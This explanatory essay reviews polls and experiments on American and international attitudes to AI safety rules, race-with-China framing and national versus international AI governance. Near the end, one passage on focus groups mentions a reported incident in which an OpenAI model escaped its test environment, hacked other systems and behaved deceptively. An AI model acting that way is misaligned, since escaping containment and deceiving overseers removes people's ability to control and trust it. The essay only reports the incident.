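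Support for export controls on AI software and hardware had changed little by June 2026, when an AI Policy Institute survey found that 72% of Republicans and 61% of Democrats were in favour. This 11-point gap between the parties was the widest in the survey. Among Republicans, 77% also preferred mandatory safety standards to no regulation, so at least 49% must have supported both export controls and safety standards.

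People can consistently support both rules at home and limits on exports, which is roughly what McGuire recommends. Swartz reports that in March 2025 a majority of voters wanted to maintain America's lead and slow China's AI development. Most voters may find slowing China more appealing than developing AI faster than China does, because slowing China seems to require no sacrifice from them.

Restricting chip exports to China could harm Americans, however. American chip makers lose sales, and China has more reason to build its own chips. If Chinese companies succeed, the United States could lose influence over them as well as revenue. None of the export questions mentioned these drawbacks, so the majorities of 60% or more are no firmer than the support for safety rules in questions that don't mention China.

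### Who paid for the polls?

Many of these polls come from organisations that want a particular result. The AI Policy Institute says it aims to teach the public and policymakers about the "urgent need" for oversight of AI, and its sister organisation lobbies for such oversight. Its questions often make caution sound attractive. In the 2024 poll, 75% of both Democrats and Republicans preferred "taking a careful controlled approach" to being first to get extremely powerful AI. But the careful approach included keeping dangerous tools from terrorists and foreign adversaries, so someone who cared only about national security could choose it without thinking about regulation.

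Support for caution was much lower on another question in the same poll. Respondents chose whether the United States should use its advantage in AI to enforce safety restrictions and testing that would stop any country from building a powerful system, or build powerful AI as fast as possible to outpace China. Half chose the first option and 23% the second. The question assumed that America was ahead and could hold everyone else back, so this wasn't a choice between safety and falling behind either.

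In its 2026 poll, the institute asked 1,007 likely voters from opt-in panels about federal oversight in eight ways. Support ranged from 59% for national-security testing to 78% for mandatory standards over no regulation. Varying the wording is good practice, and because all eight versions drew majority support, the result doesn't depend on one phrasing. But the question that produced the 78% presented the standards as a way to stop AI from helping to make bioweapons or escaping human control, while the alternative left users responsible for illegal activity. According to the institute's description, the question didn't mention China.

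The poll also found that 57% of voters would ban local data centres if the alternative was allowing them without any AI-specific rules, but 38% would if the alternative was allowing them with safety rules. Many people who choose an extreme option in a two-way question would apparently prefer something in between.

The wording of some poll questions takes the disputed point for granted. *National Tracking Poll #2605066* (2026), commissioned by Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), asked about 750 Republican voters in May 2026 whether the government should have the authority to delay an AI system if national security experts had determined that it posed a serious cybersecurity or biological threat. Of those voters, 81% said yes. But the argument over testing rules is largely about who should look for such threats and how long companies should have to wait for an answer, so someone could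 oppose routine government testing and still say yes.

The Human Artistry Campaign, a coalition of creative organisations, wants protection for artists whose work and jobs are under threat from AI. Jones (2026), in *AI guardrails more popular than beating China, survey finds*, reports that more people in the campaign's poll supported AI safeguards and copyright protection than thought it important for America to lead China in technology. These were separate questions, so the results don't show which goal people would choose over the other. The question about China also covered technology as a whole, so answers could reflect views on batteries or spacecraft.

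Sponsors' interests can't explain the whole pattern. Gallup found in 2025 that 80% of Americans preferred rules to speed, but its partner, the Special Competitive Studies Project, exists to help the United States compete in technology and had little reason to want that result. Fox News, whose audience leans Republican, found much the same. Advocacy groups' results are still likely to be too favourable to their causes on average, because they don't have to publish disappointing polls.

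### Does support for rules cross party lines?

The size of the gap between the parties depends on the question. The AI Policy Institute calls the differences "negligible", and in its June poll, 82% of Democrats and 77% of Republicans preferred mandatory standards to no regulation. But when Annenberg asked whether the government had done too little to regulate AI, 77% of Democrats said it had, compared with 53% of Republicans.

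The Associated Press-NORC Center surveyed 2,140 adults in September 2026 using a probability panel. In *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, Labow (2026) reports that 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans thought AI was developing too quickly in the United States.

The gaps probably differ partly because Annenberg asked about the government's record. A Republican who likes safety standards might still hesitate to say that Trump's administration has done too little. Questions about a rule in the abstract avoid this problem, so they are a better guide to private opinion than to whether Republicans would follow Trump if he campaigned against a particular bill. Majorities of Republicans favour rules in most of these polls, but few of the questions tell them that their party's leader objects.

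### What would falling behind involve?

Respondents to the trade-off questions above were never told how far behind the United States would fall. Falling behind could mean anything from Chinese models scoring slightly higher on tests for a few months to China gaining a lasting military advantage. The benefits are just as vague, because "stricter rules" could mean a month of safety testing for the most powerful models or a licence for every chatbot. Those rules would differ greatly in what they prevented and how much they slowed companies down.

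When a survey question leaves out details such as the length of the delay, people probably imagine ones that suit the answer they already prefer, such as a short delay if they want rules or a Chinese superweapon if they want speed. A better survey would describe one particular rule and randomly vary the length of the delay. For example, if support for compulsory testing fell from 75% with a one-month delay to 45% with a two-year delay, policymakers would know roughly how much delay the public would tolerate. The survey should also ask whether people believe the rule would cause any delay, since some may accept the trade-off only because they don't think it is real.

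The harm from falling behind could also become more vivid. Support for invading Iraq fell by 25 points when Pew mentioned thousands of American casualties. News of a Chinese AI system disabling an American power station might similarly reduce support for safety rules, while a disaster caused by a careless American company might increase it.

These polls are all American, and the same question would mean something else in most other countries. Germany and Canada, for example, have no lead to give up. Strict rules might instead delay their access to new foreign models or drive away the few AI companies they have. Falling behind could be easier to accept for people who never expected their country to lead, but losing a small domestic industry might hurt these countries more than a narrower lead would hurt the United States. European polls on technological sovereignty don't resolve this, because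 their questions were about who should supply the technology, not how strictly to regulate it.

### How much do voters care?

A September 2026 poll asked 1,502 registered voters which of 13 issues they cared about, and AI came last (Gold, 2026, *The public wants a say in AI development*). The poll's sponsor, a new organisation launched by Alex Bores, a politician who supports AI regulation, would presumably have preferred a higher ranking. In December 2025, Fox News (2025) found that 63% of voters were extremely or very concerned about AI, compared with 90% for inflation and high prices. AI ranked eighth out of ten concerns.

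AI regulation seems more pressing in other polls. *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation* (Balara, 2026) reports that 77% of voters in a May 2026 Fox poll said it was extremely or very urgent for the government to address AI regulation. The difference is that this question didn't ask about AI alongside the price of food. People can think a problem is urgent when someone mentions it and still base their vote on other issues.

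Competition with China doesn't seem to influence voters much either. In the September AP-NORC survey, about eight in ten adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same about protecting workers. Slightly under half said this about competing with China. At least three in ten adults must therefore see human control as a high priority but not see competition with China as one.

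The AP-NORC survey let people rate every goal highly, so it didn't measure which goals they would give up for others. Democrats and Republicans gave similar answers on human control, workers and technological innovation, but differed more on competition with other countries. So a politician who wants lighter rules may persuade more Democrats by talking about innovation than by talking about international competition.

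Most Americans want to slow AI development but not halt it, according to CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), also from September. In a Harvard CAPS/Harris poll published soon afterwards, 74% of voters wanted a bipartisan government agency to regulate AI, according to MediaPost's *Most US Voters Want Strong AI Regulation* (2026). Such an agency could impose anything from light paperwork to long delays, so even people who worry about China can support it.

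Neither party has gained much from this. In the AP-NORC survey, 31% approved of Trump's handling of AI. On the same issue, 23% trusted the Democrats more than the Republicans, 21% trusted the Republicans more, and 39% trusted neither. Democrats could argue that Trump is giving up safety for a race that most voters consider less important, but they would first have to convince those voters that Democrats would handle AI better.

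## Does nationalist messaging change what people support?

Polls that mention a Chinese lead in AI tend to find less support for safety rules than polls that don't, but the polls usually differ in other ways too, so the mention may not explain the gap. To find out whether a nationalist message changes opinion, researchers have to choose at random who reads it, and few have done this for AI. In the best-known experiment, from 2018, a message about staying ahead of China changed little. A warning that the AI race could cause a war slightly reduced support for military investment.

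### Three messages about an arms race

Zhang and Dafoe (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 2,000 American adults through YouGov in June 2018. They registered their analysis plan in advance, which made it harder to search for a striking result afterwards. All respondents first read that, according to leading analysts, an "AI arms race" was beginning, and that the United States and China were investing billions of dollars in AI for purposes such as surveillance, autonomous weapons and propaganda. A quarter read nothing more, and the rest each read one of three additional messages.

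- The nationalist message reported that some military and technology leaders wanted the government to invest much more in AI to stay ahead of China. It quoted a leaked memo by a senior national security official, who compared China's efforts to the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bomb.
- The war message warned that both countries might rush to deploy military AI they couldn't fully understand or control, and that accidents could escalate, even to nuclear weapons. It quoted Elon Musk, who considered national competition over AI the "most likely cause of World War Three".
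- The common humanity message gave the same warning, word for word, but quoted the physicist Stephen Hawking instead. Hawking feared that AI could be the worst event in the history of civilisation, but thought that people could also create AI "for the good of the world".

Everyone then rated two statements. The first was that the United States should invest more in military AI to avoid falling behind China, even if this made the arms race worse. The second was that it should work hard to cooperate with China to avoid the dangers of an arms race, even if it had to give up some of its advantages. Cooperation could include common safety standards, so the second statement partly measures support for international rules, but neither statement was about domestic rules.

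| Message | Agreed with military investment | Disagreed | Agreed with cooperation | Disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49% | 14% | 49% | 16% |
| Nationalist | 48% | 17% | 46% | 19% |
| War | 46% | 20% | 50% | 16% |
| Common humanity | 50% | 13% | 51% | 15% |

Each group had about 500 people, so a gap of less than about 6 points in agreement could easily be due to chance. People who read the nationalist message were, if anything, slightly less keen on military investment than people who read no message. The message may still have raised support slightly, but an increase of more than about 5 points is unlikely.

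### What does the "27%" measure?

Zhang and Dafoe report that the war message reduced agreement with military investment by 27%. The share who agreed fell by only 3 points, from 49% to 46%, so the 27% figure does not mean that about a quarter of supporters changed their minds.

The 27% is a fall in the average score. Zhang and Dafoe scored answers from 2 for "strongly agree" to −2 for "strongly disagree", and gave the overall average to people who said they didn't know. On this scale, the published answers imply an average of about 0.61 without a message and 0.45 after the war message, which is about 27% lower.

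A percentage change in a score like this depends on where zero falls on the scale. If the same answers were scored from 1 to 5, the averages would be 3.61 and 3.45, a fall of less than 5%.

The answers shifted modestly. The share who strongly agreed fell from 23% to 18%, and the share who disagreed rose from 14% to 20%. Zhang and Dafoe describe this more fairly in their summary, as a slight decrease in support.

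### Was it the warning or the quotation?

The common humanity message contained the same warning about accidents but left support for military investment almost unchanged, so the warning alone probably didn't cause the fall. Musk's mention of a world war may have lowered support, or Hawking's hopeful ending may have offset the warning.

Some of the fall could also be due to chance. Zhang and Dafoe made six comparisons, testing each of three messages against no message for each of two statements. If no message had any effect and the comparisons were independent, there would still be about a 26% chance (1 − 0.95⁶) that at least one would be statistically significant at the 5% level.

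If the war message had no effect, the chance of a difference this large would be about 2%, based on a rough calculation from the published answers. That passes the usual 5% threshold but not a strict correction for six comparisons, which would require less than 0.8%. The finding is suggestive, and campaigners should repeat the experiment before using it.

### Wanting more weapons and more cooperation

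Most people in the survey didn't treat investing in military AI and cooperating with China as opposite policies. The correlation between support for the two was −0.05. A correlation of −1 would mean that stronger support for investment always came with stronger opposition to cooperation, and 0 would mean that the answers showed no overall tendency to rise or fall together.

Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation in one answer that the other accounts for. Here that share is 0.25%, so knowing someone's view of military AI barely helps predict their view of cooperation. Even among people who had read the war message, the correlation was only −0.12, which accounts for less than 2% of the variation.

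Zhang and Dafoe conclude that anyone who wants to warn the public about an arms race needs to explain that military investment could make cooperation less likely. This may be right, but people can also have good reasons to want both investment and cooperation. For example, they may think that a rival will negotiate only with a strong opponent.

Acquiescence bias, the tendency to agree with every statement, could also have raised the correlation. People who answered carefully may therefore have seen more tension between the two policies than −0.05 suggests.

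*Ensuring the Consent of the Governed* (Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle, 2026) analysed RAND's 2025 survey of 2,000 Americans, which asked whom they would trust most to manage and operate advanced AI. For each extra point of importance that respondents gave American leadership on a 0-to-10 scale, their odds of choosing a multinational partnership over "none of the above" were about 18% higher.

However, people who valued American leadership were also more likely to choose every other option, including no oversight. They may have had firmer opinions about AI. Their odds of choosing the US government rose slightly faster, by about 26% per point. Wanting the US to lead seems compatible with supporting international oversight, but it doesn't make people prefer that option.

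### Everyone had already read about the race

The main weakness of the 2018 experiment is that even people who read no extra message had read about an arms race. Zhang and Dafoe compared race framing alone with race framing plus another message, so they didn't test the effect of race framing itself. Both statements also mentioned China and the arms race.

Suppose that reading about the race raised support for military investment from 35% to 49% in all four groups. The nationalist message would still seem to have no effect, because the increase would have happened before the groups read different things. To detect this increase, the researchers would have needed a fifth group that read nothing about a race and rated statements that didn't mention one.

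People in the 2018 experiment were already thinking about a race with China, which may explain why the nationalist message had so little effect. American polls compare answers with and without a mention of other countries, and mentioning foreign weapons raises support for autonomous weapons by about 15 points. The experiment shows that one more nationalist paragraph adds little when people already have the race in mind, so it is weak evidence that race framing has no effect.

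### What Americans thought of China's AI in 2018

In another part of the survey, Zhang and Dafoe asked a random half of the sample to rate American AI research against that of other industrialised countries, and the other half to rate China's. In the first group, 46% rated American research above average or the best in the world, and in the second, 53% said the same of Chinese research. Many people didn't know, and among those who gave a rating, the figures were 60% for the United States and 72% for China.

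Nobody compared the two countries directly, so these figures don't show how many people thought China was ahead. But many Americans evidently thought highly of Chinese AI years before DeepSeek's success, so a message that China was catching up would have added little to what they already believed. Zhang and Dafoe thought the public was underrating both countries, since no more than 10% called either one the best in the world. They also warned that exaggerating China's abilities could worsen tensions.

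Respondents also estimated the chance that the two countries could cooperate on each of five problems. The average estimate was highest, at 48%, for making AI safe and aligned with human values. The published answers imply averages of about 45% for preventing AI cyberattacks and 43% for banning lethal autonomous weapons. The average was about 40% both for protecting privacy from AI surveillance and for guaranteeing a good standard of living to people who lose their jobs to automation.

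These averages are close together partly because the most common answer for every problem was that cooperation was as likely as not. They also measure what people expect rather than what they want, so someone who thinks a ban on autonomous weapons has a 40% chance may still want the government to try for one.

### Rivalry and foreign technology

Later experiments have examined how international rivalry affects views of particular technologies. *Public Opinion and National Security* (Singer, 2024), an Oxford dissertation, studied Britain, Taiwan and Israel. In Britain, which has to manage relations with both the United States and China, people preferred to buy technology from friendly countries. In Taiwan, where many people see the chip industry as protection against Chinese attack, competition with an adversary made people more willing to bear economic costs.

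Willingness to bear costs could affect AI policy in either direction. Someone who would pay more to keep an industry out of a rival's control might also accept weaker safety rules to help that industry. But Singer's experiments were about what people buy and what they would pay, so they are weak evidence of what people think about rules on testing AI.

A US pilot study came closer to measuring support for regulation. In *International Competition and Technological Preferences*, Zhang and Zu described an AI or electric-car technology to 199 people and asked whether the government should restrict or encourage its use. They randomly varied how advanced the technology was and what kind of country owned it.

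Average support was 3.04 overall, and foreign ownership lowered it by 0.58 points. The margin of error is about 0.43, so the direction of the effect is fairly clear but its size isn't. The pilot's results conflict on whether rivalry matters more than foreignness. Support for technology from friendly countries was 0.3 points higher than for technology from competitors in the group averages, but 0.3 points lower in the statistical model. Zhang and Zu plan to survey 2,200 people in each of the United States and China, which should settle this.

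The pilot also suggests that nationalism can increase support for some kinds of regulation. Someone who wants the government to restrict a Chinese chatbot might still want fewer rules for American companies. Researchers who ask whether nationalism makes people favour or oppose "AI regulation" in general could therefore miss two opposite effects.

Cheng (2026), in *One Schema, Two Verdicts?*, found that messages about a technological threat from abroad made people feel less positive about a foreign AI system. Cheng doesn't name the country where the experiment took place, but the study also covers a sanctioned domestic hardware company and a celebrated domestic AI agent, which suggests China. Another experiment described the same AI model, with the same performance, as coming from the home country, a rival power or an international open-source community. Cheng concludes that people judge AI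 by its geopolitical identity as well as its abilities.

Disliking a foreign AI system doesn't necessarily protect people from its influence. *The persuasive power of large language models* (2026) reports an experiment in which a chatbot, randomly labelled American or Chinese, discussed one political and one non-political topic. The label made no difference to how persuasive the chatbot was. This fits the finding that most people who distrust American models still use them.

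### A reminder of the race, in China

In an experiment reported in *US-China Tech Decoupling Increases Willingness to Share Personal Data in China*, Lee, Larsen and Wu (2025) reminded some Chinese internet users of China's competition with the United States in AI, and others of American sanctions on Chinese technology companies. Both reminders made people more willing to share their personal data with private companies.

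This is probably the best evidence that describing AI as a race between countries can make people give up a protection. Chinese users who share more data put their privacy at risk, perhaps to help their country's companies compete. Americans who accepted less safety testing for the same reason would be making a similar choice.

However, choosing to share your own data is different from supporting a safety rule that applies to everyone. A patriotic user might share their data and still want strict rules on what companies do with it. People in China may also think it prudent to sound helpful when a survey mentions a national struggle.

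Lee and colleagues think nationalism explains the result, because the reminders had more effect on men and university graduates. But the reminders also made people more likely to think that data helps Chinese companies compete in AI. Some people may have shared more because they had learned that their data was useful, without feeling any more patriotic. The researchers could separate the two explanations by telling another group that data improves AI, without mentioning the United States.

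### Slogans and focus groups

Message tests measure how much people like an argument, which is easier to measure than whether it changes their minds. For *How U.S. Voters Feel About AI Accelerationism*, Toscano and Stone (2026) showed almost 6,200 Americans quotations from well-known people without naming the speakers. In one, David Sacks, then a White House adviser, said he wanted to "do everything we can to help our companies win", remove red tape and build more AI infrastructure than anyone else.

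| Speaker | Message | Agreed | Disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pope Leo XIV | Builders of AI must cultivate moral discernment | 60% | Not given |
| Senator Josh Hawley | AI harms working people and serves a powerful elite | 44% | Not given |
| Sam Altman | AI will speed up science and improve lives | 38% | 18% |
| David Sacks | America must help its companies win | 35% | 21% |
| Marc Andreessen | Developing AI is a moral obligation | 32% | 31% |

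The appeal to winning was a little less popular than the appeal to science, and about 44% of people neither agreed nor disagreed with it. Toscano and Stone conclude that Americans are sceptical of accelerating AI. They work for the Institute for Family Studies, which opposes federal limits on state AI laws, but loaded wording doesn't seem to explain the low support for Sacks' quotation, since they used his own words. The quotation didn't mention China, though, and it combined several ideas. Someone could want American companies to win without wanting to remove red tape.

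In July and August 2026, the research company Engagious ran "dial tests", focus groups in which people turn a dial up or down to show how they feel about a script as they listen. Engagious reported that conservatives worried more than liberals that other countries, especially China, would get control of chips and use them against the United States (*Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests*, 2026).

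Some conservative men also worried that if America regulated itself, nothing would make China do the same. Most of these men therefore supported a binding international agreement that would cover both countries, although the same worry is usually used to argue against domestic rules.

This reasoning is interesting, but the focus groups don't measure how common it is. "Most" of "some" conservative men in a few groups could be a handful of people. The script recommended both safety rules and stronger export controls on chips, so participants didn't have to choose between restraining China and restraining American companies.

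### Imagining a crisis

Researchers have also posted a few very small experiments online that tested whether imagining a crisis changes how people think about cooperation. In one, 42 members of an online community interested in AI and rationality estimated the chances that the United States and China would cooperate in four ways over the next 100 years. About half first imagined being the American president and read that China's AI had begun to improve itself rapidly and would soon control the country's military. In the scenario, advisers unanimously recommended an immediate strike, and 38% of this group authorised it.

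People who read about the crisis put the chance of an agreement against AI-designed biological and chemical weapons at 48%, compared with 39% in the other group. Their estimates were also 5 to 7 points higher for mutual inspections, a pause in AI development and a joint research project.

These differences are too small for such a small experiment to measure. Suppose each group had 21 people and the standard deviation of their estimates was 25 points, which is plausible for guesses between 0% and 100%. The margin of error on the difference between the groups is then:

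1.96 × 25 × √(1/21 + 1/21) ≈ 15 points

All four differences are well within it. The researcher reports that a combined test of the four questions was statistically significant, but the same people answered all four, so a few optimists landing in the crisis group by chance would have raised every estimate. A test that treats the answers as independent would overstate the evidence. The questions also asked what people thought would happen, not what they wanted.

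Two similar pilots, with 39 and 40 Americans, did measure attitudes to cooperation. One used the crisis scenario, and the other asked people whom they would trust with sole control of superintelligent AI. Neither produced a significant change in those attitudes. In the crisis pilot, 90% of conservatives and 20% of liberals authorised the strike, but the two groups had similar views on cooperation.

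These results are no more conclusive. With about 20 people in each group, only a very large effect would be visible. Average agreement that no single country should control superintelligent AI also started above 6 out of 7, so it had little room to rise. A study would need about 200 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a 7-point difference in estimates like those in the first pilot.

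### The experiment that is still missing

No published experiment seems to have randomly assigned people to hear AI described as a race with China and then measured their support for domestic safety rules. The closest results concern data sharing, foreign products and military AI. In an American experiment on autonomous weapons, for example, mentioning foreign competition raised support for the weapons but didn't change support for global limits on AI in war.

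A message can change people's opinions on AI regulation in an experiment. In *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025) gave some of their 2,142 American respondents a positive message about AI's effects on the environment. The message reduced support for regulating AI and increased support for subsidising technology that uses it. A message about national survival might have a similar effect.

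In a good test, everyone would answer the same question about one rule, such as compulsory safety testing before release, and the question wouldn't mention other countries. Beforehand, one group would read nothing, another would read about competition with China, and a third would read about AI development in a friendly country. A fourth would read about competition with China along with a counterargument, such as the fact that Chinese companies face security assessments too. If support for the rule were lower only in the group that read about competition with China without the counterargument, rivalry would be the likely cause, and the counterargument would have offset its effect.

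When support is near 50%, an experiment needs about 1,600 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a 5-point shift, and fewer than 200 per group to have the same chance of detecting a 15-point shift. The 2018 experiment had about 500 per group, so it could easily have missed a 5-point effect.

### What could weaken the effect?

Most Americans have already heard about the AI race. In Gallup's 2025 survey, 85% agreed with a statement about global competition for the most advanced AI. In the same survey, 80% preferred safety rules to speed, so most of those who agreed with the statement must also have preferred safety rules. These people seem to accept that there is a race without concluding that their country should drop its rules.

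This wide exposure also limits what experiments can show, because an experiment today measures only the effect of hearing about the race once more. If years of speeches have already reduced support for regulation by 10 points, the experiment won't detect that change because it is present in every group.

Opposing messages may also weaken the effect, possibly to very little. America's New Majority Project raised the threat of China leading in AI in a poll that included no opposing messages, but in an election voters would also hear about job losses, harm to children and the risk of losing control of AI.

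The messages in most experiments are also short. The nationalist message in 2018 was two paragraphs long, and people read it once, during a survey that covered many other topics. Zhang and Dafoe suggest trying opinion articles or videos, which can explain why one policy might interfere with another.

### What could strengthen it?

Party leaders might persuade people who aren't persuaded by an anonymous paragraph, because voters without a settled view may adopt their party's. AI is not yet a strongly polarising issue, according to Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026), who surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy. The Annenberg Public Policy Center similarly thinks the American public is waiting to see what politicians will do.

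The 2018 nationalist message didn't test whether the messenger's party matters, because it quoted an unnamed official. *Liberties and Partisanship under Straining US-China Relations* (bin Oslan, 2025) describes an experiment that is a better model. It tested whether Americans will accept weaker civil liberties when their own party calls for it. The 3,281 participants read about a possible conflict with China, and the source of the message varied at random. Researchers could test support for AI rules in the same way, by attributing one argument to Trump, a leading Democrat or nobody.

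Leaders may not have much influence over public attitudes to AI, since most Republicans want mandatory safety standards despite Trump's talk of winning the AI race. But he has not yet made opposition to a particular safety law a test of loyalty.

Repetition could also make nationalist messaging more persuasive, because people tend to find a claim more believable when they have heard it before, and politicians repeat the same line for years. But a slogan may have had most of its effect by the time it is familiar.

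A real crisis would probably change public attitudes more than any message. Singer found that Israelis became more hawkish in response to Hamas attacks even when the Iron Dome missile defence system greatly reduced the physical danger. People may react similarly to a foreign AI attack that does little damage.

Real events can also increase support for safety rules. In its July focus groups, Engagious used warnings from Musk, Altman and Amodei about catastrophic risks from AI, which conservatives found unconvincing. By August, it had dropped the warnings and instead described a real incident in which an OpenAI model escaped its test environment, hacked others and behaved deceptively. Most participants hadn't heard of the incident, many were horrified, and catastrophic risks no longer seemed far-fetched to them. But Engagious also changed other parts of the script, so the incident may not fully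 explain the different response.

The closest thing to a national shock over Chinese AI came in January 2025, when DeepSeek released a cheap, capable model and share prices fell around the world. Issues & Insights (2025) polled 1,478 American adults within days and concluded that the news bothered them "quite a bit". But without answers to the same questions from a few weeks earlier, nobody can tell how much of that worry was new. Researchers can't randomly assign people to live through a crisis, so to measure the effect of the next one, they need to ask about AI rules regularly before it happens.

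## Do people want AI governed by their own country or internationally?

In most of the countries where researchers have compared the two, people slightly prefer international rules for AI to national ones. Chinese respondents prefer national rules, and Americans have no clear preference. People in most of these countries care much more about whether the rules put safety first than about whether one country or many make them.

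### Nine choices between two proposals

The most direct comparison comes from Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, a conjoint experiment that ran in seven countries in December 2025. Its 14,239 participants, at least 2,000 in each country, came from the online panels of the survey company Dynata. Each person made nine choices between two proposals for regulating AI: three about the workplace, three about policing and three about warfare. The proposals varied at random in three ways:

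- The purpose was either to strengthen people's safety against harm from AI or to strengthen innovation.
- Either government authorities or technology firms would develop the rules.
- The rules would apply at either the national or the international level. An introduction described international rules as ones that many countries agree on.

People chose 51.5% of the international proposals and 48.5% of the national ones. The gap between proposals that aimed at safety (56.3%) and those that aimed at innovation (43.7%) was about four times as large. These shares are marginal means.

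| Country | International rules chosen | National rules chosen | Lead of international over national | Lead of safety over innovation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Africa | 53.5% | 46.5% | +7.0 | +14.2 |
| India | 52.7% | 47.3% | +5.4 | +3.0 |
| Brazil | 52.3% | 47.7% | +4.6 | +9.3 |
| Germany | 52.1% | 47.9% | +4.2 | +21.0 |
| Britain | 51.7% | 48.3% | +3.4 | +22.2 |
| United States | 50.2% | 49.8% | +0.4 | +16.8 |
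| China | 48.0% | 52.0% | −4.0 | +1.3 |
| All seven | 51.5% | 48.5% | +2.9 | +12.5 |

Lundgren and Tallberg write that people in all seven countries put safety before innovation, but in China and India the lead is small enough to be due to chance. The figures for India, South Africa and Britain are less precise because few people with little schooling answered the survey there, so the researchers let some of them count for as much as 16 or 17 average respondents.

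### How strong is the preference for international rules?

The marginal means understate how often people picked international rules over national ones, because in about 43% of the pairs both proposals were national or both were international. Choices in those pairs always average 50%. If *x* is the international share in the remaining 57%, then 0.43 × 50 + 0.57 × *x* = 51.5, so *x* is about 52.6%. The same calculation gives 61% for safety.

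Even so, this preference is weak. People chose the proposal that came first on the page 55.8% of the time, so a proposal's position mattered more than whether its rules were international. The random order keeps this from biasing the results, but such a weak preference probably wouldn't decide many votes.

The preferences look weak partly because some respondents weren't reading the questions. About 39% failed an attention check that told them to tick only "Radio" and "TikTok" in a list of news sources. People who choose carelessly pull every result towards 50%, and the preferences were slightly stronger among those who passed.

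Participants also rated each proposal from 1 to 7. International rules raised a proposal's average rating by only 0.06 points, and even the less popular features averaged above the midpoint of 4. Many people would apparently accept either national or international rules.

People's support for an AI rule depends much more on its purpose than on whether it is national or international, so they prefer a national safety rule to an international rule that promotes innovation. The published estimates imply that, when a government writes the rules, people would choose the national safety proposal over the experiment's other proposals about 56% of the time on average, and the international innovation proposal about 47% of the time. A government that offers an international agreement with weak safety rules may therefore please fewer people than one that passes strong safety rules at home.

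### Why warfare stands out

The preference for international rules was strongest for warfare, at 5.0 points, compared with 2.2 for the workplace and 1.6 for policing. This makes sense, because a country that limits its own weapons gains little safety if its enemies don't do the same. A town, by contrast, can limit its police's use of facial recognition regardless of what other countries do.

The survey's wording may also have contributed to this result. Before the choices about warfare, participants read about worries over arms races and the international laws of war. The introductions to the other two subjects mentioned job losses, bias and privacy, but nothing international. Lundgren and Tallberg could test this by removing the references to arms races and international law for half of the participants.

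The preference for international rules also varied with the order of the subjects, and was 2.8 points stronger when a subject came last than first. That difference is almost as large as the overall preference, so people seem to hold their opinions on this question loosely.

### Are the AI powers different?

Lundgren and Tallberg suggest that people in China and the United States are less willing to accept international rules because their countries lead in AI. A leading country has more to lose from rules that bind everyone. People's preferences on trade similarly reflect how well their country competes.

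Seven countries are too few to test this. China and the United States are also the two main military rivals in the survey, and both are large enough to expect others to follow their rules. Germany, Britain and India are among the top ten countries in the AI index that Lundgren and Tallberg use, and all three publics prefer international rules.

The American result is about zero, with a fairly small margin of error of about 1.3 points, and is clearly different from the German one. But the gap between Americans and Britons is 3.0 points, with a margin of about 3.1, so it could be due to chance.

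In China, trust in the government may explain the preference for national rules as much as rivalry does. Chinese respondents preferred rules from government authorities to rules from technology firms by 10.5 points, by far the largest such gap in the survey and more than twice their preference for national over international rules. Li found that Chinese respondents trust their own government most on AI, which gives them a reason to want it in charge even if they don't see other countries as rivals. Some may also have chosen national government because it felt like the safest answer to give.

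The experiment didn't specify which countries the international rules would include. An American might have imagined an agreement with Canada and Japan, or one with China, and could feel very differently about the two.

### Nationalists without a preference

Before the experiment, participants said whether their country should work with others on global problems even if this reduced its sovereignty. Those who agreed preferred international rules for AI, which is unsurprising because the two questions are nearly the same.

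Those who disagreed showed almost no preference between national and international rules, although they had just said that they didn't want to give up sovereignty to solve global problems. People with nationalist views may be less opposed to international AI rules than politicians assume. But these respondents may also have paid little attention to the word "international" in a proposal that gave no details of what their country would have to give up.

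Neither left-right ideology nor social position made a clear difference to people's views on national and international rules. However, well-paid, highly educated professionals and managers were 8.5 points less keen on putting safety first than people with none of those advantages.

### What kind of agreement do people want?

In a larger experiment, *Mass Politics of Global AI Governance*, by Gallego, Kuo and Raviv, asked 45,135 adults in the United States, Britain, Germany, Japan, India and China to choose between different international agreements. The polling firm Respondi ran the survey between June and August 2024. The results come from presentation slides, and the researchers don't appear to have published a full paper yet.

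| Feature | Options |
|---|---|
| Members | 40, 80, 120 or 160 of the world's 195 countries |
| Who leads in writing it | The UN, the EU, the United States, China, or India and Brazil |
| Enforcement | Global, multilateral, domestic or none |
| Subject | User data, job losses, discrimination, misinformation, autonomous weapons, or AI risks in general |

People's strongest preference was for agreements with many members. They also liked agreements with some means of enforcement, and in every country they preferred the UN to lead. But every option was an international agreement, so the experiment didn't test whether people would prefer national rules.

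Large agreements may be popular because people reasonably worry about countries that stay outside. If so, which countries join matters more than how many, because an agreement between 160 countries could still leave out China or the United States. An agreement between 40 countries that included both would cover most of the world's AI computing capacity.

People may prefer the UN because it belongs to neither side. Americans and Chinese people who would never accept the other country's leadership can both accept the UN's. The UN might also just be the most familiar name. The preference concerns who writes the proposal, and people might feel differently about UN inspectors having the right to enter their own country's data centres.

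Personal data was the most popular subject for an agreement, even though people most often named weapons and job losses as their main worries about AI. Gallego and colleagues aren't sure why, but suggest that people may expect privacy rules to work better. This would fit with the preference for enforcement, since an agreement that nobody can enforce offers little protection against weapons.

This result and Lundgren and Tallberg's finding about warfare can both hold, because the two experiments made different comparisons. Lundgren and Tallberg compared national and international rules for the same subject, while Gallego and colleagues compared international agreements on different subjects. Someone can think that rules for AI weapons should be international and still be more eager for an agreement on personal data.

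Gallego and colleagues also compared how many nationalists and non-nationalists supported at least four of the six agreements they were shown, but the results appear only in a chart without numbers. In their conclusions, the researchers say that support was somewhat higher among young and highly educated people, but don't mention nationalism. This hints that the difference between nationalists and non-nationalists was modest at most, though its size is unclear without the numbers.

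### Whom would Americans trust to run advanced AI?

In its 2025 survey of 2,000 Americans, RAND found that people strongly supported oversight of the most capable AI systems but were much less sure who should be in charge of it. On a scale from 0 to 10, 78% rated the importance of oversight at 6 or more, and 48% gave it a 10.

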